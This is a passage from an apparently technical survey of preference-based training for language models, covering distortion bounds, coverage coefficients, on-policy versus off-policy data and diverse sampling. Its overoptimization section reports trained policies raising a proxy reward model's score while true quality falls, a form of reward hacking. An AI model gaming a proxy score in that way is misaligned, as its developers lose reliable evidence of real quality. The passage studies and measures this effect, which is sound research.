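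The *distortion* of a training method is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove these bounds for unlimited data:

| Method | Policy free to leave the reference model | Policy kept within a KL limit |
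|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF or DPO | At least about $\beta$, at most on the order of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially in $\beta$; no bound if the two responses in a pair are not independent |

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning, which uses a preference model to train a policy that no permitted rival can beat more than half the time. The best possible average utility is at most $\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$ times the policy's, and this bound is exact. If users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so the policy is guaranteed at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The Borda count selects the same response as RLHF when there is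 no KL limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the Borda count's upper bound from 5.5 to 4.7 at this value of $\beta$.

No method can avoid the loss in the first row, because a small group with strong preferences can cancel out a large group with weak ones. Every pair then splits 50–50, and the data doesn't show which response the small group values so highly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes this effect in terms of how users are weighted. For linear rewards and normally distributed features, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's utilities, in which strong preferences count for less. The weights also depend on which pairs people compare.

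The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the sampling policy and the reference model. A small version of the construction has three responses and $\beta = 4.6$:

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Share of the sampling policy's output | 1% | 1% | 98% |

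Users prefer a to b 68% of the time, but almost all comparisons involve c. Against c, response b wins 5.9% of the time because a few users like it a lot, while a wins 4.8%. The reward model therefore scores b above a. This would do no harm if the trained policy could choose c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the reference model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, a tight KL limit leaves the policy to choose between a and b, and RLHF trains it to choose b. Average utility is then 0.05, whereas choosing a would give 0.19.

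This is a worst case, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the sampling policy and the reference model are the same. The guarantee for Nash learning assumes a finite list of responses, each with some chance of appearing in a comparison, and the data required grows quickly as the rarest response becomes rarer. The guarantee also concerns the average user, so a minority may still do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the same guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once.

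### Coverage and extrapolation

In the examples so far, people had judged every response at least once. Real preference data is much sparser. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

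A reward model can score responses nobody judged because it predicts scores from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn preference probabilities this way if the true reward depends smoothly on the embedding. Sports analysts do something similar when they rate a new team by its players before it has played a match. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments showed that the prediction becomes less reliable when new text combines features that rarely appeared together in the judged responses.

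*Coverage* describes how well the judged responses include those the trained policy produces. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines a *coverage coefficient*, which for a trained policy $\pi$ and a sampling policy $\mu$ is

$$C(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1 if the trained policy and the sampling policy are identical, and lower values mean better coverage. If the trained policy always writes a response that the sampling policy writes 10% of the time, the coefficient is 10. If the sampling policy never writes that response, the coefficient is infinite.

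The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error in a score, after removing any constant that applies to all responses to a prompt. Rewriting an average over $\pi$ as a weighted average over $\mu$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C(\pi, \mu)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}$$

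If the root-mean-square error on judged responses is 0.1 points and the coefficient is 100, the average error on the trained policy's responses could reach 1 point. An error that large would lead the reward model to predict a 73–27 preference split between two equally good responses.

The coefficient grows quickly with response length. If the trained policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the sampling policy does, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000. The inequality then guarantees very little, though the reward model may still score the response accurately if it resembles judged ones in the ways that matter to people.

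Pukdee and colleagues offer a measure that takes this resemblance into account. Their *connectivity* is low if two reward models of the kind being trained could agree on the compared pairs and still disagree about the responses in the test. To try it on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with labels from a stronger reward model:

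| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mostly safety) | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Results on all four datasets were much better than chance, so extrapolation often works. The two datasets with low connectivity had the worst results. Results were better on UltraFeedback than on SHP, even though UltraFeedback has lower connectivity. The paper attributes this to larger gaps between the scores of UltraFeedback's responses. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor can calculate connectivity without collecting new human judgments.

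### Overoptimization

A reward model's average error on ordinary responses can be misleading because training moves the policy toward responses with high scores, including those that score high by mistake. *Overoptimization* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models and check their accuracy. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting responses.

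One way they optimized was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

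The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance.

The gold model labeled every pair it received, so neither voluntary voting nor discarded labels distorted the data. Overoptimization happened even though the unobserved judgments were missing at random.

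Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they ruled out the simpler one that the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Such noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make it fall.

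A small example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how a rare response can cause the reversal. A model has five possible outputs, and the one the proxy overrates most has a probability of 0.5%. As n grows, best-of-n sampling first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. The bad output has a 2% chance of appearing among four samples and a 99% chance among 1,000. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which the proxy and the true quality are positively correlated on the original model's output, so checking that correlation would not reveal the danger.

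Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Written scoring criteria don't prevent it either. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

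Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the average gain over the original policy is at most

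$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so picking one gains nothing on average. At best, a policy finds the highest of about $2pM$ random draws, and the value of that draw grows very slowly with $M$. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the limit on the gain requires raising $2pM$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

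Real reward models can learn about a response from judgments of similar ones, which this theory rules out. Aouad and colleagues therefore repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on new prompts, so any improvement had to come from extrapolation. Responses improved, and the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, though, $\log M$ itself fitted almost equally well.

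### When a limit on leaving the reference model helps

Since the trouble comes from responses that the sampling policy rarely writes, an obvious defense is to stop the trained policy from writing them too often. The KL penalty in RLHF does this to some extent. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on its score:

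$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big]} \le e^{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\beta}$$

$\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. If scores span 4 points and $\beta$ is 1, no response can become more than 55 times as likely as it was. The coverage coefficient is then at most 55 if the sampling policy is also the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the limit is about $10^{17}$, which is too large to offer any protection in practice.

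A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage, because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose a policy devotes 10% of its output to a response that the reference model writes once in a million times, and otherwise stays the same. Its KL divergence is about 1.06, slightly less than for best-of-7 sampling, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000, while that of best-of-7 can't exceed 7. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

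*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus one. This penalty therefore increases much more than a KL penalty when a rare response becomes common.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies reward models that are accurate only on typical outputs. It defines $\varepsilon$ as the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two reference-model responses is better. Best-of-n makes any response at most $n$ times as likely, so it raises the disagreement rate to at most $n\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this limit is 10% for best-of-100 but 100% for best-of-1,000, where it guarantees nothing.

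Their remedy is to draw many responses and return a random one from the top-scoring fraction $1/M$, instead of always returning the highest. With $M = 10$, the method picks at random from the top tenth. No response then becomes much more than ten times as likely as under the reference model, however many samples the developer draws. Errors on rare responses can therefore do only limited damage, but the method also misses good responses that the reference model rarely writes.

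That loss is unavoidable if the developer has only the reference model's samples and the reward model's scores. Sriraman and Block prove that a low error rate can still leave a large *regret*, the gap between the win rate of the chosen policy and that of a better one. Suppose the reward model underrates a group of excellent responses that make up 1% of the reference model's output. Its error rate is at most about 1%, but a policy that produced those responses 50 times as often would produce them half the time. A developer who relied on the reward model would have no way of finding that policy, and the regret could be on the order of one half.

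*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO can favor responses the reference model never produces, even when its error on the reference model's responses is small. The penalty in RLHF rules these out because it measures divergence on the policy's own responses, and it becomes infinite if the policy can produce even one response that the reference model never does.

Sriraman and Block's guarantees concern win rates, not average reward. A win rate counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Average reward can therefore fall a lot even when a reward model has a low disagreement rate, if its few mistakes involve the worst responses.

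## Taking responses from the model being trained or from other models

A penalty keeps a model away from responses that nobody has judged. A developer who is still collecting data can instead have people judge those responses. *On-policy data* consists of judgments of responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. *Off-policy data* consists of judgments of responses from an earlier version, another model or people. On-policy data usually works better, but there are exceptions, and many of the experiments supporting this finding involved no new judgments.

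### Fresh responses and fresh judgments

Suppose a company has 20,000 pairs of responses from last year's model, each with a human judgment, and wants to train a new model. It could train the new model directly on the old pairs with DPO. It could instead train a reward model on the old pairs, sample fresh responses from the new model during training, and have the reward model score them. Or it could pay people to judge the fresh responses.

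Researchers usually call training on old pairs *offline* and both alternatives *online*, but only the new human labels fill in missing human judgments. The reward model learned what people prefer from the 20,000 old pairs, so using it to score a million new responses adds nothing to what the company knows about people's preferences. A separate AI judge would add information, but about the AI's judgments rather than people's.

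Lambert estimates that each human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, so another 20,000 judgments would cost $20,000 to $200,000 or more. The company would have to pay that again once the model had changed enough.

### Collecting labels in rounds

Developers have collected labels in rounds to keep the reward model reliable as the policy improved. They sampled responses from the updated policy, had people judge them, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this practice in work by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Bai and colleagues (2022), and calls it effective but expensive and slow.

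Gao and colleagues used their overoptimization formula to predict the benefit. If reinforcement learning moves the policy a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

The last term is the gain from collecting labels repeatedly. At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about $0.69\,b\,d$. The formula implies that four rounds would gain four times as much as one if a developer stopped every round at its best point. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round add together. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when rounds become very short.

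In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of responses from the latest policy for 1,000 prompts. Results improved from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

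Fresh responses seem to have helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. In one version, Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model only on the latest round's pairs, so the training set never grew. The fourth round still gave much better results than the first. The first round's gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth round's stayed positive. Pooling the pairs from all rounds worked best, though it used four times as many pairs by the final round.

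Restarting the policy from the initial model in each round was the most reliable approach. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimized and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for collecting in rounds. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy has a simple linear form. Let $R$ limit the distance between the initial policy and the ideal one, let $\varepsilon$ be the error the developer will accept, and let $C$ measure how poorly a policy at distance $R$ can cover the ideal policy's responses. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of pairs required is:

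| Where the responses come from | Pairs required |
|---|---|
| Initial policy only | At least $C/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Current policy, in about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds | The larger of $C$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ in each round |

With $C = 5{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the table gives 500,000 pairs if all come from the initial policy, or four rounds of 5,000 if the policy is updated between rounds. Updating reduces the total because each batch moves the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes the next batch more informative. The omitted constants can be large, so these numbers show how the requirements scale and are not a guide to how many pairs to buy.

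Both approaches need a first batch of about $C$ pairs. If the initial model almost never writes a good response, $C$ is very large, and sampling from that model is a slow way to improve it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly says that training on a model's own responses mostly reshapes what it already produces.

### Why fresh responses help without new judgments

Much of the evidence for on-policy sampling comes from comparing old preference pairs with fresh responses judged by a reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on four datasets: summaries, conversations from the public model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

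An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model labeled all the original pairs in place of people. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on those pairs. In the online runs, a second model of the same size first learned to predict preferences from the pairs, then labeled new responses from the policy as it changed. Both used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Both methods began with the same labels, so extra judgments from the golden model can't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tested five other explanations:

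| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more responses | Save all the online pairs, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rate stayed low, only slightly above the starting model's |
| Offline policies are worse at recognizing the better response | Compare each policy's accuracy on the original pairs with its win rate | Preference models were more accurate than policies, but more accurate policies didn't write better responses |
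| The loss function is at fault because it also pushes down losing responses | Train only on the winning responses | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

In the shuffling experiment, the same pairs were more useful when the policy trained on them at about the point when it would have written them. But mild shuffling did no harm, which is encouraging for anyone collecting human labels, since these always arrive a little after the model has produced the responses.

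Coverage explained more of the gap in some settings. When the policy trained only on winning responses, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. The shuffled pairs also closed more of the gap for larger policies on two of the three datasets.

Offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the original pairs. Online policies picked it in less than half but wrote better responses. For anyone monitoring a DPO run, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor way to choose between trained models.

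In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues varied which models wrote the offline pairs. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early stage of online training worked much better than pairs with both responses from later stages. If the starting model was unlikely to write either response, a large difference in quality between them did not make up for it.

### Coverage near the reference model

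*The Importance of Online Data* explains part of the gap by how much coverage each method needs. The analysis assumes that the judged responses come from the reference model. For DPO, the guarantee requires *global coverage*, meaning that for some constant $C$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

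A policy could put all its probability on a single response, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. For language, that makes $C$ astronomically large.

For RLHF, this limit has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within a divergence of $2S/\beta$. For both RLHF and DPO, the shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error in the learned scores. The constant $C$ is never larger for RLHF than for DPO and can be much smaller, though it may still be large.

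The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses a case with three responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO could produce a policy that gives A and B each 61% of their ideal probability and the remaining 39% to C, which nobody has judged. The scores implied for A and B are then both 0.05 points too low. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between these scores, so the loss is as low as for the ideal policy. RLHF's KL penalty would rule out this policy.

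The paper's remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on old pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses, which need no labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still did worse on this task than reinforcement learning with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares chat responses with a reference model's, HyPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 30.7%.

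### When judging is easier than writing

That remaining difference might come from the training algorithm, since DPO and reinforcement learning optimize differently. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by using DPO for both sides of the comparison.

They also compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries. The offline version trained on the human-judged pairs. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 fresh responses to each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, training settings and number of training steps. Online training still did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, whether it used all the preference data or only a fraction. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, again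 with no new human labels.

This is puzzling, because Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that reward models and policies can express the same set of scores.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. With limited data, a reward model can learn a fairly simple scoring rule, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. DPO has to search all the policies the model can represent for a good one, which requires more data.

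Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that the scoring rule is simple. The advantage of online training nearly disappeared for two-word summaries, which are only slightly harder to write than to judge. It also disappeared when the score measured overlap with a particular reference summary. Scoring that overlap requires knowing the reference text, and a model that knew the text could copy it.

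Swamy and colleagues report more evidence against other explanations than against their own. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from more training data. They tested only one kind of task and fairly small models.

A company with old preference pairs may therefore make better use of them by training a reward model before it pays for new labels. The reward model can still make mistakes on unfamiliar responses. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less like those in the original pairs, and the policy's win rate eventually fell.

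### When another model's responses work better

A developer can also buy fresh judgments of another model's responses. *CroCo* (2026) compares the two sources for EuroLLM-9B. Pairs from EuroLLM itself improved results in 10 of 14 settings, while pairs from aya-3B gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper concludes that the results depend on whether the responses come from the model being trained, not on how good they are. But aya-3B is a much smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model's responses would have helped.

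In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared responses from the model being trained with responses from Qwen2.5-72B. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from each model. The same reward model scored both sets, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each set formed a pair. The comparison therefore resembles the choice a developer faces when they can afford new labels for either source.

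For a version of Mistral 7B with basic instruction training and little else, Qwen's pairs gave clearly better results. For models that had already gone through extensive post-training, the model's own pairs were usually as good or better. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Model being trained | Other model | Own pairs | Other model's pairs |
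|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 68.4% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 50.4% | 50.7% |

Qwen's responses had higher average reward scores than those of Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, but training on them gave slightly worse results, so better responses didn't guarantee better training data. The drop was larger with Athene's pairs, which lowered Gemma's score by 11 points.

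Wang and colleagues also had Qwen write the first few tokens of each response, typically two to eight, and the model being trained write the rest. This raised the win rate to 50.6% for Llama-3 and 71.9% for Gemma-2-9B. In one example, Gemma had declined to describe a specific event. When the answer began with "A few years ago", Gemma described one in detail, and the reward model scored that response higher, though no person judged whether it was better than declining.

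Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, argue that the better source changes as training progresses. They compared a model's own pairs with those in UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, and used a preference model called PairRM to label both. They also propose a simple test for choosing between them. For each prompt, PairRM compares the model's own responses with the UltraFeedback ones, and the developer uses whichever source wins more often. The win rates below are again from AlpacaEval 2.0:

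| Starting model | Comparisons its own responses won | Win rate before training | After UltraFeedback pairs | After own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference training | 40% | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on UltraFeedback pairs | 66% | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
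| Phi-2 | 23% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the source that gave the higher win rate in 14 of 15 cases, although some differences were under one point. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on the model's own pairs. Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback pairs then improved the model more.

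The two papers disagree about why outside pairs help early on. Wang and colleagues credit the quality of Qwen's responses. Sun and colleagues credit variety, because pairs from Llama-3, which had higher quality but less variety than UltraFeedback's, improved the untrained Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own pairs did. The papers' results are also less independent than they seem, since Zephyr is a lightly trained version of Mistral 7B.

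Switching sources does not always work, either. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3 with SLiC-HF instead of DPO, switching from UltraFeedback pairs to pairs of the model's own responses lowered its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### Choosing a source

A developer can begin with a human version of the test by Sun and colleagues, in which people compare a response from the starting model with one from the alternative source on each of 400 prompts. This estimates the win rate to within about five percentage points and would cost roughly $400 to $4,000 by Lambert's estimate. The 400 judgments can also go into the training data, since each pair includes a response from the starting model.

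The test can mislead when the alternative is a much stronger model. Qwen's higher reward scores suggest that its responses would have beaten those of Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, yet both models learned more from their own. The choice should therefore also depend on how much post-training the model has had:

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| No money for new labels | Train a reward model on the old pairs and use it to score fresh responses. If that is too complex, use DPO with a KL penalty on fresh responses. |
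| The model's own responses win at least half the comparisons | Pay people to judge the model's own responses, in about three rounds if the budget allows. |
| Its responses lose, and it has had little post-training | Start with pairs from stronger or more varied models, then repeat the test and switch when the model's own responses catch up. |
| Its responses lose to a much stronger model, but it has had extensive post-training | Use its own responses by default. Try a small training run on each source before paying for the stronger model's pairs. |
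| Its responses lose, and no stronger model is available | Use a public set of varied pairs, but expect limited gains until the model can write acceptable answers more often. |

A developer who can fund several rounds of labeling should pool the pairs from all rounds, restart training from the initial model each time, and record which version wrote each response. Wolf and colleagues did not test how to divide a fixed number of labels among rounds. Kim and colleagues' theory supports larger batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters most.

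If response pairs from other models are a bad fit, the model being trained may get better at picking the winner in each pair while people see no improvement in what it writes. One way to check the fit before training is to measure how probable the outside responses are under the model. On the scale that Wang and colleagues used, a model's own responses usually score above 0.9 and other models' responses below 0.6. A fall in the probability of winning responses during training is a weaker sign of a bad fit, because Tang and colleagues saw it in their online runs too.

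If the developer switches to the model's own responses too early, annotators will often find both responses in a pair bad. Training may then make the model worse, as it did for Phi-2.

An outdated reward model can still do well on old test pairs, so the developer should compare its choices with people's on a few hundred pairs from the latest policy. The developer should buy new labels if agreement has fallen, or if the reward model's scores are rising but people don't think the responses are getting better.

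## Choosing which responses to compare and which comparisons to keep

After choosing a model to supply the responses, a developer still has to decide which responses people will see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, annotators will usually have only secular replies to choose from, and collecting more labels won't show how many people wanted a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) uses this example to motivate a large comparison of what people choose with what models write.

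### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favorite from four responses to each. One was the default response of the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers had selected the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them.

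The analysis uses two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity. A choice at the traditional or survival end scored 0, a balanced choice 0.5, and a choice at the other end 1. Each person's position on a scale was the average of their scores. People differed widely within every country, but the scales explained little of the difference between countries. Hiring annotators in more countries would therefore not be enough if they all saw the same kinds of response.

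Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on each scale for both scales.

The 41% describes how people's values compared with the models' when people chose among the three selected responses, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. The calculation leaves out every choice of the default response, which people picked 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people who favored those values often had two suitable options.

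### Getting different responses to one prompt

Developers usually fill a comparison by *independent sampling*, in which the model answers the same prompt several times without seeing its earlier answers. If a response has probability $p$ of expressing traditional values, a set of $k$ responses includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

On average across the models, 15% of four-response sets included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival response. If $p$ were the same for every model and prompt, it would be about 4% for traditional responses, and a developer would need about 23 responses per prompt for 60% of sets to include one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because the wording can vary while the values stay the same. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its replies with "Of course!"

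Sampling responses from several models also helps if the models differ in the relevant way, but the 21 models in the study mostly leaned the same way.

*Negatively correlated sampling* makes a response less likely to enter a set that already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The instruction didn't name any values, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. In GPT-4o's replies about procrastination, one now suggested working for five minutes first and another defended taking a break.

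To see whether the extra variety helps training, the researchers built three datasets from the same PRISM prompts. The first used independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the response in each set that expressed it best. The researchers trained models on these choices, then asked GPT-4o how often the trained model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised training and DPO, where 50% means no change:

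| Value the training favored | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The study tested four methods and two model sizes for each value, and negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations. Even models trained toward the values they already favored improved more with these samples, because the sets included contrasting responses.

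GPT-4o both chose the training labels and graded the results. On 120 hand-labeled pairs, it was 85.8% accurate on the first scale and 78.3% on the second. The experiment can still fairly test whether a dataset lets a model learn GPT-4o's preferences, but it covers only two scales and doesn't establish that people would like the trained models better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence against ordinary sampling is stronger than their evidence that negatively correlated sampling helps with other kinds of preference.

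They then collected human judgments this way. Their public dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different responses and one default response. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so an analyst can see how their opinions differ.

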